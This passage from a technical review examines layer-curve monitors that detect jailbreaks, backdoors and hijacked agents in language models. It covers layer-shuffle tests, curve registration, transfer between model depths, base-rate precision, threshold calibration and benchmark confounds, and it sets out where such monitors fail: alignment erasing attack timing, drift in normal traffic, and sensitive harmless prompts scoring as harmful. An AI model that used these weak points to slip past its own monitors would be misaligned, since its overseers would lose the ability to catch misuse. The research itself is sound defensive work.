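The two networks also differ in architecture. The LSTM can combine information from different steps as it processes them, while the order-blind network can do so only after averaging. On ARC-Challenge, the order-blind network also seems to have been a poor classifier. It scored 68.7% on the dataset's own test questions, below the linear probe's 75.3%, although it had access to far more of the model's computation.

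A cleaner experiment would retrain the same LSTM with the tokens in their normal order and the layers within each token in a fixed scrambled order. Its architecture, number of weights and access to the text would stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would come from scrambling the layers.

### Shuffling and refitting

Riccio and Maturo (2026) ran a test of this kind outside monitoring. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, they used layer curves to predict how long people look at a word while reading. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into a probability for the actual next word. The curve is that word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, at each layer from first to last.

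They summarised each curve by its resolution depth, which is the average position of its changes, with each change weighted by its size. If the surprisal over four steps goes 8, 4, 3, 3, 2, most of the change comes early and the resolution depth is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it goes 8, 8, 7, 6, 2, the start and end are the same but the depth is 0.75. They also fitted a functional regression to the whole curve, with a coefficient curve made of eight B-splines and a penalty on roughness.

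The data covered about 82,000 words from eight collections of reading times, and ten language models. Riccio and Maturo measured how much each method improved predictions on held-out text, after allowing for final surprisal, word length, the best single layer and other factors. They then repeated the analysis with five fixed shuffles of the layers, always leaving the last layer in place. The gains are in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood per word:

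| Method | True order | Shuffled layers |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution depth | 0.257 | −0.016 |
| Functional regression on the whole curve | 0.168 | 0.121 |

The functional regression kept most of its gain after the layers were shuffled. The difference of 0.047 between the original and shuffled orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). This comparison comes close to directly measuring what smoothness contributes, since the regression had the same scores in both cases and only their order changed. Riccio and Maturo attribute the small size of the difference to the average surprisal over the layers, which helps prediction and doesn't depend on their order.

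Resolution depth lost its whole gain when the layers were shuffled, which shows that a feature designed around their order can depend on it completely. The shuffled list may still contain the information, because shuffling changes what the formula measures, and a more flexible model might recover the same pattern. The average surprisal alone gave a gain of 0.137, and resolution depth added only 0.101 to it, an increase that was not quite significant.

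All these effects are small. Adding the final layer's surprisal to a basic model improved predictions by about 12 on the same scale. Reading times are also averages over many people, and a gradual effect on them may have little in common with an attack. The experiment is more useful as an example of how to test a monitor than as evidence of what the result of that test would be.

### Paths through image models

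De la Jara and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Truth as a Trajectory*, built a detector for unfamiliar images. It subtracts the average path of the predicted class from an image's path. A small network then predicts the remainder at each layer from the remainder at the layer before, and large errors suggest an unfamiliar image. They added this error, with a small fixed weight, to a detector that uses only the final layer. This lowered the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95% in 131 of 152 combinations of image model and benchmark. The average reduction over all 152 was 4.3 percentage points.

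De la Jara and colleagues report that performance was consistent under fixed shuffles of the layers, even though their method seems to depend on order because its small network predicts the next layer. They give no figures for this result. They also replaced the small network with sequence models of about the same size that used all the preceding layers. On average, an LSTM performed about as well as the small network, and the other sequence models did slightly worse. Sequence models improved detection on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, but made it worse on DeiT3-B, a transformer.

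The paths have some structure along the network. An image's state at one layer predicted its state at the next much better than another image's state did, and predictions became less accurate as the gap between layers grew. But predicting backwards was easier than predicting forwards in every type of network the researchers tried. This can happen if one layer holds a number $X$ and the next holds both $X$ and $X^2$, because a linear model can recover the earlier layer perfectly from the later one but cannot fully predict the later one from the earlier. The researchers warn against treating either direction as a kind of time.

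De la Jara and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffles do not settle whether an ordered model beats an equally capable model that receives the same states as an unordered set, a comparison they did not run. The evidence from their study and *Truth as a Trajectory* is divided, and the two studies differ in the kind of model, the task and the way they test order.

### A test for monitors

Two other experiments shuffle layers for different purposes. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) changes the order in which a model for tabular data runs its layers. Average accuracy over 60 datasets fell from 0.806 to 0.650, so the model's computation clearly depends on the order, but the experiment doesn't test whether a detector benefits from knowing it. Pandey and colleagues shuffle the hidden states as a control before measuring the length and curvature of a path, and expect both measures to become uninformative.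 This control tests only those geometric features, much as the earlier shuffle tested only resolution depth.

To test whether layer order helps a monitor, a researcher could compute the layer scores once and fit a detector that uses their order, with the layers in their true positions. The researcher would then draw a random order, apply it to every calibration and test input, and refit the whole detector, including its smoothing parameter and alarm threshold. Keeping the old smoothing parameter would bias the comparison against the shuffled version, which may need much less smoothing. If layer order carried no information, the true order would have a one in 20 chance of giving a higher detection rate than all of 19 random orders at the same false-positive rate.

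For monitors based on displacements, it matters whether the shuffle comes before or after the displacements are computed. Shuffling the displacement scores tests only whether their order helps, and it would not change the output of Min and colleagues' monitor. Shuffling the hidden states first would also replace each layer's contribution with the difference between two unrelated states. Any drop in performance could then come from worse measurements at each position, even if the detector did not use their order.

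Reversing the layers is a useful extra check. Every layer keeps its neighbours, so a roughness penalty works exactly as before, but an LSTM may give a different result. Randomly shuffling the layers separately for each input would show how much the detector depends on the layer labels. The experiment should also include a detector that ignores layer order, such as the Mahalanobis distance. If its scores changed after the same shuffle was applied to every input, that would reveal a mistake in the experiment.

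The comparison should also use calibration sets of different sizes. If the order helps only as regularisation, its advantage should be largest with a few hundred prompts and shrink as the detector gets enough data to learn the relations between layers.

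## Can layers be treated as a smooth axis and curves aligned along it?

Smoothing a layer curve assumes that neighbouring layers behave alike. Registration, which stretches or shifts curves until their features line up, also assumes that the same event can happen at different depths for different inputs. Both assumptions suit growth curves, since children grow gradually and some reach puberty earlier than others, but neither is obviously true of a neural network.

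### Differences in height and differences in timing

Curves can differ in how high their features are (amplitude) and in where along the axis those features occur (phase). Mixing the two distorts even simple statistics such as the mean. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of chemical spectra from forty wines. The spectra share a group of sharp peaks, but acidity shifts these peaks sideways, so the peaks of the average spectrum are lower and wider than those of almost any real wine. Functional PCA is also affected, because it can describe a sideways shift only by adding and subtracting heights. *Amplitude and phase variation of point processes* (2016) explains that this makes the components more diffuse and forces the analyst to keep more of them.

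Registration describes the sideways movement with a warping function $\gamma$. If network depth runs from 0 to 1, $\gamma(t)$ is the depth at which the observed curve $x$ reaches the stage that a reference curve reaches at $t$. The aligned curve is then $x(\gamma(t))$, which is the same as the observed curve if $\gamma(t)=t$. The warp must increase so that events keep their order, and it usually keeps both ends in place, with $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma(1)=1$.

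### Finding the warp

Landmark registration lines up a feature that every curve has, such as a peak. For a layer curve, the landmark could be the first layer where the score exceeds a threshold, which is how HERALD defines its onset layer. If the reference curve crosses the threshold at a depth of 0.25 and a new curve crosses it at 0.5, the simplest warp runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.25, 0.5) to (1, 1). The method fails for curves without the landmark. HERALD's safe prompts mostly give flat or wavering curves, so many normal inputs would have no landmark to align.

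Dynamic time warping, which researchers first used for speech, needs no landmarks. It pairs the points of two sequences $p$ and $s$ in order, allowing one point to pair with several, and looks for the set of pairs $M$ with the smallest total difference. *Dynamic Weight Alignment for Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) writes the resulting distance as

$$\mathrm{DTW}(p,s) = \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \lVert p_i - s_j\rVert$$

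The sequences (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1) have a distance of 0, because both zeros in the first can pair with the single zero in the second.

Stretching the axis can also hide real differences in height. Marron and colleagues tried to align two peaks that had the same shape and position but different heights, so they were already aligned. Minimising the squared difference still produced a warp, which squeezed the taller part of one peak into a narrow spike and reduced the measured difference from 0.500 to 0.024. A penalty on extreme warps reduces this "pinching", but the analyst must choose its size.

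### The square-root slope function

Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric*, avoid pinching by replacing each curve with a function of its slope:

$$q(t) = \operatorname{sign}(x'(t))\sqrt{|x'(t)|}$$

By the chain rule, the warped curve $x(\gamma(t))$ has the slope $x'(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)$, so its square-root slope function is $q(\gamma(t))\sqrt{\gamma'(t)}$. If two curves undergo the same warp, the squared distance between them becomes

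$$\int \bigl(q_1(\gamma(t)) - q_2(\gamma(t))\bigr)^2\,\gamma'(t)\,dt = \int \bigl(q_1(u)-q_2(u)\bigr)^2\,du$$

where $u = \gamma(t)$. The distance therefore stays the same. Ordinary squared differences lack this property, because stretching a region where two curves differ makes that region count for more.

The same substitution shows why pinching no longer works. The squared size of $q$ is $\int |x'(t)|\,dt$, the curve's total rise and fall, which no warp can change. This total is 2 for a peak of height 1 and 4 for a peak of height 2, so their square-root slope functions have sizes $\sqrt{2}$ and 2. The distance between these functions is therefore at least $2-\sqrt{2}\approx 0.59$, however much we warp either curve.

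The method then gives two separate distances. The amplitude distance is what remains after the best alignment:

$$d_a = \inf_\gamma \bigl\lVert q_1 - (q_2\circ\gamma)\sqrt{\gamma'}\bigr\rVert$$

The phase distance measures how far the best warp $\gamma^*$ is from doing nothing:

$$d_p = \arccos\int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma^{*\prime}(t)}\,dt$$

It is 0 if the curves are already aligned, and it can never exceed $\pi/2$.

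This method has a serious gap for monitoring because it compares curves by their slopes, which don't change when a whole curve moves up or down. An input that scores 0.3 too high at every layer therefore has an amplitude distance and a phase distance of zero from the normal curve. The monitor would have to keep the curve's starting value as a third score to detect it.

### Two curves that registration makes identical

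Suppose two inputs to a 32-layer model produce the same S-shaped curve at different depths. Curve A stays at 0 until layer 5, rises linearly to 1 at layer 9, and stays there. Curve B makes the same rise between layers 17 and 21. Their midpoints are at layers 7 and 19. Before registration, the curves differ by 1 at nine layers, and the Euclidean distance between them is about 3.3.

A warp that sends layer 5 to layer 17 and layer 9 to layer 21, with straight lines in between, turns B into an exact copy of A. The amplitude distance is 0. The slopes of the warp are 17/5, 1 and 11/23 over stretches of 5, 4 and 23 layers, so the phase distance is

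$$\arccos\frac{5\sqrt{17/5}+4+23\sqrt{11/23}}{32} \approx 0.43$$

If normal inputs rise at about layer 19, with a standard deviation of two layers, and attacks rise at about layer 7, the timing separates them by six standard deviations. A detector that aligns the curves and discards the warps would have an AUROC of 0.5.

This could happen in practice, because Mohammad and Bayazıt found that the average onsets for jailbreaks and direct harmful requests were nearly seven layers apart in Llama-3.1-8B, another 32-layer model. Aligning the curves would remove most of that difference. It could also blur the depth bands in which Min and colleagues found different threats.

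Marron and colleagues point out that timing can be a nuisance, the main subject or one half of a joint pattern, depending on the application. A monitor can keep the warps as data. *Generative Models for Functional Data using Phase and Amplitude Separation* (2012) runs functional PCA on them. *Elastic depths for detecting shape anomalies in functional data* (Harris, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives every curve two outlier scores, its median amplitude distance and its median phase distance to the other curves. If most inputs in the example followed curve A, curve B would have a normal amplitude score and a high phase score.

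The phase score alone would not be enough either. *Functional outlier detection for density-valued data* (2021) tested a detector that used only the warps and reports that most of its alarms were false when the simulated outliers differed in shape but not in position.

Setting a separate threshold for each score can miss an unusual combination of the two. In the growth data that Marron and colleagues discuss, early growth spurts tend to be stronger than late ones, so a spurt that is both early and weak might be rare even if its timing and strength are each ordinary. If onset and height are related in normal layer curves, using a joint covariance matrix would catch such a case.

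Flat stretches of a curve also make the warp ambiguous. Curves A and B are flat over 28 of the 32 layers, where many different warps produce the same aligned curve. The phase distance of 0.43 assumes the simplest warp, and a more contorted one would give a higher distance for the same input. On the nearly flat curves of safe prompts, the warp might mostly reflect small wobbles. Since normal inputs set the alarm threshold, this would make the phase score less sensitive to real attacks.

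### Does anything within one model need aligning?

Gertheiss and colleagues explain that comparing curves point by point makes sense if the same position means the same thing for every curve. Age in years doesn't meet this condition, because two eleven-year-old girls can be at different stages of puberty. Layer number seems to meet it, since layer 7 applies the same weights to every input. The monitor also measures every curve at the same layers, so the sampling needs no alignment.

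Registration could help if a model reaches the same stage of processing at different layers for different inputs. For example, it might settle on an answer to an easy question by layer 10 but to a hard one only by layer 25. If normal prompts varied like this, aligning their curves would narrow the normal range and make unusual shapes easier to detect. But *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found only limited evidence, in some larger models, that easier tasks need fewer layers.

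*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) tested for early stopping differently, by measuring how far each layer of Pythia-410m, a 24-layer language model, rotated the hidden states of about two million tokens. Almost all tokens kept changing by similar amounts throughout the middle of the network. Only 0.4% stopped early, and those that the researchers checked were the first tokens of their documents. This suggests that curves of step size have little timing variation to remove. Other timing differences are still possible, because two tokens could rotate by similar amounts but reach the same result at different layers.

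Within one model, aligning normal curves has little demonstrated benefit, and aligning attack curves could remove the feature that distinguishes them. It seems safer to leave the curves unaligned and add the onset layer as a feature, as HERALD does.

### Gradual positions, abrupt directions

The rotation measurements also show how smoothly the hidden state changes across layers. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, but a typical middle layer turned it by only about 26 degrees (0.45 radians), so neighbouring hidden states in the middle had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The pattern was similar in other Pythia models and in Qwen-2.5, but in the OPT models the last layer did not turn the hidden state by a large angle on average.

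On a smooth path, each step points in nearly the same direction as the one before. Small steps alone don't make a path smooth, since a random walk also has small steps. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that the displacements of neighbouring layers were nearly uncorrelated in direction.

To interpret this, they trained small networks to imitate deeper ones. The deeper network's hidden states followed a smooth path when all its layers had the same weights, but a path resembling a random walk when the layers had independent weights. In the second case, the imitating network's displacements looked much like those of the language models. The researchers conclude that most middle layers probably make similar corrections whose errors partly average out, though they can't rule out other explanations.

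If a representation follows a random walk across layers and a monitor projects it onto one fixed direction, neighbouring scores will be close together, but the slope between one pair of layers will be a poor predictor of the slope between the next. Smoothing with the usual roughness penalty, which penalises changes in slope, would remove much of the normal variation. A penalty on the differences between neighbouring scores would be more suitable, although it would also flatten a genuine jump.

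Some changes happen at particular layers. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) compares neighbouring layers using centred kernel alignment, which is close to 1 when two layers arrange the same inputs in nearly the same way. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the arrangement shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15. The space spanned by the top three principal components changed sharply at layers 4 and 12. These positions were similar for all the datasets tested but differed between models.

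The small changes after layer 15 may be compatible with a 90-degree turn at the last layer, because centred kernel alignment ignores any rotation that applies equally to all inputs. The last layer could turn every hidden state without changing how the states are arranged relative to each other. A monitor that measures raw angles would record a large jump there, while one that measures distances between inputs might record almost no change. How smooth the curve is therefore depends as much on the chosen layer score as on the network.

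Pandey and colleagues describe a more orderly path with three phases. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. They also measured a convergence index, the average distance between prompts from different categories minus the average distance within a category. It stayed near zero in the early layers and began to rise sharply at about the midpoint, as prompts from the same category, such as those about animals, gradually grouped together.

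Their turning angles are hard to reconcile with the random walk. The angle between neighbouring displacements averaged 0.27 to 0.83 radians, depending on the model and type of prompt, whereas unrelated directions would give about 1.57. Averaging the hidden states over tokens might explain part of the gap, because it can cancel movements specific to one token and keep those that all tokens share. The evidence from Pandey and colleagues is also weaker, because they used 150 short prompts and three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they attribute a key ratio to "mock data" in one figure caption.

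### Raw values, end layers and the choice of basis

Standardising the scores at each layer removes any jump that every input makes at the same layer, so such a jump is not itself a reason to avoid smoothing. The case for smoothing depends on whether the remaining deviations vary gradually from layer to layer. Angles and similarities averaged over many inputs cannot show this, but an operator can check it with the calibration set.

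One check is to predict each standardised score from the average of its two neighbours. If scores have a correlation of $r_1$ one layer apart and $r_2$ two layers apart, the error has a variance of

$$1 + \frac{1+r_2}{2} - 2r_1$$

compared with 1 for a guess that always equals the mean. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.81, the error variance is about 0.1, so neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.09, it is about 0.95, and a smooth curve would be a poor description of normal inputs.

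Even in the first case, smoothing before detection could flatten an informative spike. With only 28 or 32 values per input, therefore, raw scores and a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix are a better default.

An operator who wants a smooth basis should not make it too coarse. Six cubic B-splines over 32 layers have knots about ten layers apart, so they would blur two sharp changes at layers 4 and 12. Placing knots closer together around known change points would help. Fitting the first and last layers separately would also help, by keeping an unusual score at one end from affecting the fit in the middle.

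The end layers can be treated separately without being dropped. Min and colleagues found signs of attacks near both ends of the network, and the OPT result suggests that no fixed rule about the last layer will suit every model.

### Moving a detector between models of different depth

The best argument for treating layers as a continuous axis may be that it could help a detector transfer between models of different depths. An operator with a well-tested detector for a 28-layer model might want to use it on models with 32 or 48 layers. A covariance matrix for 28 scores can't be applied to 48, but relative depth puts all the curves on a common scale. Layer 7 of 28, layer 8 of 32 and layer 12 of 48 are each a quarter of the way through.

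There is some support for comparing layers by relative depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps from the hidden states of a shallower model to those of a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seemed to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) assumes that layers at the same relative depth are equivalent, such as those at 75% depth in a 32-layer and an 80-layer model.

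*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) matched all the layers of two models at once without using their order. Early layers still matched early layers, and one layer of a shallow model often matched several consecutive layers of a deeper one. But matching the right layers improved the reconstruction only modestly. Between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2, the reconstructed activations had a correlation of 0.558 with the real ones, compared with 0.510 with the layer matches shuffled. Between Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B, the correlations were 0.383 and 0.374, respectively.

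Relative depth may also be the wrong scale for some features. Pandey and colleagues emphasise that the sharpest turns fall in a similar part of each network, but their layer numbers allow another interpretation:

| Model | Number of layers | Layers with the sharpest turns | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2–5 | 17–42% |
| TinyLlama | 22 | 5–10 | 23–45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 5–9 | 18–32% |

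For the two deeper models, the layer numbers agree at least as well as the percentages do. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues' results suggest a mixture of both scales, because the large turns at the ends occupied one layer each at every network depth and only the middle stretched. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses the term "depth warping" for matching features that occur at nearby but not identical depths in two networks. Registration makes more sense between models than within one, because a single warp per pair of models would correct the scale without removing the timing differences between inputs.

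The heights of the curves need correction as well. In the Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to depth, so doubling the depth would reduce the turn from 0.45 to about 0.22 radians per layer. A detector calibrated on the shallower model would flag every normal input to the deeper one. Standardising the scores using clean prompts run through the new model would fix this, but the operator would need a new calibration set, which is most of what an anomaly detector requires anyway.

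Resampling also loses detail. Linear interpolation from 48 layers to 32 points takes a value every 1.5 layers, which preserves the value at every third layer and averages each pair in between. A spike at a single layer therefore loses half its height unless it falls on one of the preserved layers.

*Where Position Matters* (2026) interpolates in this way to transfer a profile over layers between models of the same family. It uses the profile to decide how to allocate position information rather than to detect attacks. The paper proves that the error in the transferred profile is at most the measurement error in the original profile plus the mismatch between the two models after rescaling. An operator would still have to measure that mismatch on the new model.

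The benefit could be larger for detectors that use labels. HERALD's seven features have the same meaning in any model, so its small classifier might transfer if the onset layer were expressed as a fraction of depth. The harm directions would not transfer, because each model has its own coordinates. Translating hidden states between models can also fail even when the fit is good. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a learned map that matched the second model's states well offline, but replacing the real states with the translated ones badly damaged performance, even after correcting for their much smaller size. A monitor only has to classify the states, which is less demanding, but the result is a reason to test a transferred direction before relying on it.

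The closest existing design is *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026), which detects hallucinations, fluent answers that are factually wrong. It converts any model's layers to a sequence with a fixed number of positions and adds features from four points at set fractions of the model's depth. It selects evenly spaced layers from models with more layers than positions, and repeats the last layer of models with fewer to fill the remaining positions. With 32 positions, the middle of a 48-layer model would fall at position 16 and the middle of a 28-layer model at position 14, so the main sequence does not give the two models quite the same axis.

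Alvi and colleagues tested the detector on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which both have 32 layers, and they report generalisation between languages rather than between models. No study appears to have calibrated a layer-curve detector on one language model and measured its detection rate on another of different depth. Such a study would need to compare matching by layer number, by relative depth and by a fitted warp, using the same small set of clean prompts from the new model for each method. It should also include a detector calibrated from scratch on those prompts, since a transferred curve is useful only if it outperforms that detector.

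## Do the gains hold in deployment?

Most of the tests so far contained about as many attacks as normal inputs, but attacks are usually rare in real traffic. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 15%, within the range that Min and colleagues measured on backdoored models, would raise about 150,000 false alarms. Even if it caught every attack, fewer than 0.1% of its alarms would be genuine. A monitor that caught 70% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about 6.5% of its alarms would be genuine.

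### Rare attacks

Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, depends on the detection rate $r$, the false-positive rate $f$ and the share of inputs that are attacks, $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

At a detection rate of 70%, the false-positive rate in the example would have to fall to 0.007%, or 70 false alarms per million requests, for half the alarms to be genuine.

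AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it doesn't reflect this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the effect on detectors that look for signs of attack in records of agents' tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be only 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every attack detected. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and normal sessions, the same error rates would give a precision of about 80%.

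Precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were "hard negatives", chosen to be difficult to tell from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also checked eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that F1 has the same weakness because it includes precision. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% has an F1 of 92% on a balanced test, but below 0.4% when one input in 10,000 is an attack. HERALD's advantage of about one F1 point over the best single layer is therefore weak evidence about how the two would compare in use.

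*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical behaviour, assumes a much higher rate of bad cases, 8%. It sets targets of at least 75% detection and at least 70% precision, and none of the models tested met both. At 75% detection, reaching 70% precision would require a false-positive rate of about 2.8% if 8% of cases are bad, and about 0.003% if one in 10,000 is bad.

Curve methods were tested at much less demanding thresholds. Dadalto and colleagues reported detection at a false-positive rate of 5%, as did Zhang and colleagues for MTK, and Min and colleagues aimed for 10%. Among the monitors discussed so far, only Anthropic's probes were tested at 0.1%. Curves might still improve detection at such low rates, but a higher AUROC or F1 doesn't show that they would, because the improvement could come entirely from thresholds nobody would use.

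### Setting the threshold from a few hundred examples

An operator sets the threshold by running normal examples through the monitor and picking a score that few of them exceed. With 200 examples and a target false-positive rate of 10%, the threshold could be the 20th-highest score. If new normal inputs come from the same source as the examples, a new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 intervals that the 200 scores create. Twenty of those intervals lie above the threshold, so the expected false-positive rate is 20/201, just under 10%.

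The true rate varies from one set of 200 examples to another with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, so an operator aiming for 10% could easily get 7% or 13%. The relative error is larger at lower rates. With a target of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points.

A target false-positive rate of 0.1% requires more than 200 examples. Even if the operator sets the threshold at the highest of the 200 scores, the expected false-positive rate is 1/201, or about 0.5%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 examples, none of which exceeds the threshold. For the 0.007% in the earlier calculation, the number is about 43,000. A formula, such as the chi-squared distribution for the $T^2$ score in functional PCA, can give a threshold above the highest observed score, but it relies on the shape of the distribution's extreme tail, where 200 examples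 provide almost no evidence.

These numbers apply to curves, unordered vectors and probes. Detectors that also learn their mean, covariance or components from normal inputs need additional normal inputs to do so.

Some monitors can't reach a low false-positive rate, no matter how many examples the operator has. Suppose a language model grades requests from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of harmless requests a 10. Any threshold that flags anything then flags at least 2% of harmless requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this minimum the saturation floor.

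### Changes in normal traffic

The calculation also assumes that harmless inputs stay the same, but users find new tasks, companies connect new tools and news changes what people ask about. Suppose a monitor uses one normally distributed score and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If the average score of harmless inputs rises by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4%. A rate of 0.1% would rise to about 0.5%, nearly five times as many false alarms.

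A detector that combines many layers can be more sensitive to such changes because it adds up small deviations. This helps it detect a diffuse attack but also makes it react to a diffuse, harmless change. If 28 independent layer scores each shift by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate of their Mahalanobis distance rises from 1% to about 8%. A single-layer monitor would be affected more if the change were concentrated at its layer.

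*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measured how a text-based jailbreak detector aged. It compared a small language model fine-tuned on one month of data with a version retrained every week. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed version detected 95.8% of later jailbreaks and the retrained version detected 99.7%. Weekly retraining worked just as well when the labels came from the paper's own automatic labelling system. The gap of about four points is small, but detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate don't show how far an old threshold would drift.

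Performance can fall much more in a new setting. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one agent benchmark and tested them on another, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One type of detector had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark. A language model that judged each action, without training on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930. At an attack rate of 2%, however, its precision would be 9.6%, meaning about 90% of its alarms would be false.

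Abbasi and colleagues traced some of the failures to tools that were missing from the training data. When the training data covered less than about 50% of the tools, detectors that had been better became worse. The cause was an "unknown tool" input whose weights had never been trained. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely fixed this. The finding applies less directly to hidden-state monitors, but a calibration set that lacks code or Welsh, for example, leaves a similar gap.

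Recent traffic, which seems the obvious source of new calibration data, may contain attacks. If enough of them enter the calibration set, functional PCA can model their pattern as normal variation, as in the earlier example with the bump at layer 2.

### Unusual, sensitive and harmful inputs

Even with a stable threshold, a monitor may respond to something other than harm. An anomaly detector may flag a very long document or an unfamiliar file format, and a classifier may rely on length or topic if its harmful and harmless training examples differ in those ways.

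*What Intermediate Layers Know* provides a clear example. At a chosen layer, its method applies the model's final output step to each token's hidden state, which gives a probability for every possible next token. It then calculates the entropy $H_t$ of these probabilities at each position $t$ in the prompt. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The best detection score on two of the three models was simply the share of steps at which entropy moved in a set direction:

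$$\text{monotonicity} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\mathbf{1}\bigl[d\,(H_{t+1}-H_t) > 0\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $d$ is −1 for the Llama and Qwen models, where harmful prompts had more downward steps, and +1 for Gemma.

At about 69% of network depth, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama-3.1-8B when the harmless prompts were mostly routine requests. With harmless prompts on sensitive subjects instead, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste," the AUROC fell to 0.348, which means the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Qwen3-8B had almost identical results, and on Gemma-7B the AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.436.

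The researchers conclude that the measure reflects the structure of a prompt rather than harm. They have not yet compared it with baselines that use only length or topic, and one of their supplementary results suggests that this comparison is important. On Llama, the highest entropy of any token at the first layer had an AUROC of 0.930, nearly as good as the best score in the middle of the network, although the model has done very little processing at that point. This maximum tends to be larger in longer prompts, so length might explain much of the result.

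The researchers also argue that sensitive harmless prompts are uncommon in ordinary use, but even uncommon prompts can cause trouble. If a million requests include 100 attacks and 1% are sensitive but harmless, the sensitive harmless requests outnumber the attacks by 100 to one.

### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Research on hallucinations offers the most thorough check for misleading benchmarks. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, with all 22 run on Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller selection on eleven other models.

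In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording. To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that compares only the words of the answers and has no access to the model. On one of these datasets, HaluEval, the control had an AUROC of 0.98. They treated a detector's result as suspect if it was within 0.05 of the control's.

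They also repeated one HaluEval test with answers the model generated freely, and the score of their own detector, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. For high scores, they calculated confidence intervals and shuffled the labels to check that the AUROC dropped to about 0.5. The shuffling test can't detect this problem, though. A detector with a perfect score on another dataset, MedHallu, passed the test, even though Hussain and Kantarcioglu attributed its success to the answers in the prompt.

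The results that held up best came from HaluBench, where the model answers freely. Supervised probes did well there, while many methods without labels did little better than chance. Three of the detectors also bear on the value of a path through the layers. SAPLMA is a probe at one layer. DRIFT uses the differences between hidden states at four layers, along with the lengths of these differences and the angles between the states. A control version simply joins the hidden states from upper layers into one vector. These are the average AUROCs over twelve models:

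| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, one layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT, differences between layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Upper layers joined together | 0.718 | 0.883 |

Taking differences between layers did not help on either dataset. This fits the earlier algebra, since a linear probe on the joined states can already learn any weighted difference between them. On HaluBench, the joined layers also had little advantage over a single layer.

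Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its reported results. It describes the text control as near chance on freely generated answers, but the main results give that control an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may explain part of the probes' success even there. The paper also says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, but its results include a 0.39 and a 0.78. The 0.78 comes from a method that compares ten sampled answers. If that score is correct, the dataset is less difficult than the paper suggests.

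Jailbreak and backdoor tests don't usually put an answer key in the prompt, so they avoid that exact fault, but the broader problem remains. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, for example, a detector could learn to recognise whether a prompt came from Alpaca or AdvBench. To check for this, researchers can train or calibrate a text-only detector on the same examples as the hidden-state monitor. If it performs equally well, the test gives no reason to use hidden states.

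Good performance by a text-only detector does not always indicate a flawed benchmark, however, because a jailbreak is a piece of text and unusual wording may be a good sign of one. But the wording might not still distinguish attacks from the harmless requests a service actually receives. Backdoor tests need the same control as prompt-injection tests, with a harmless phrase in place of the malicious one, because a monitor that flags both versions has detected an odd insertion rather than the backdoor.

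### Warnings before and during the reply

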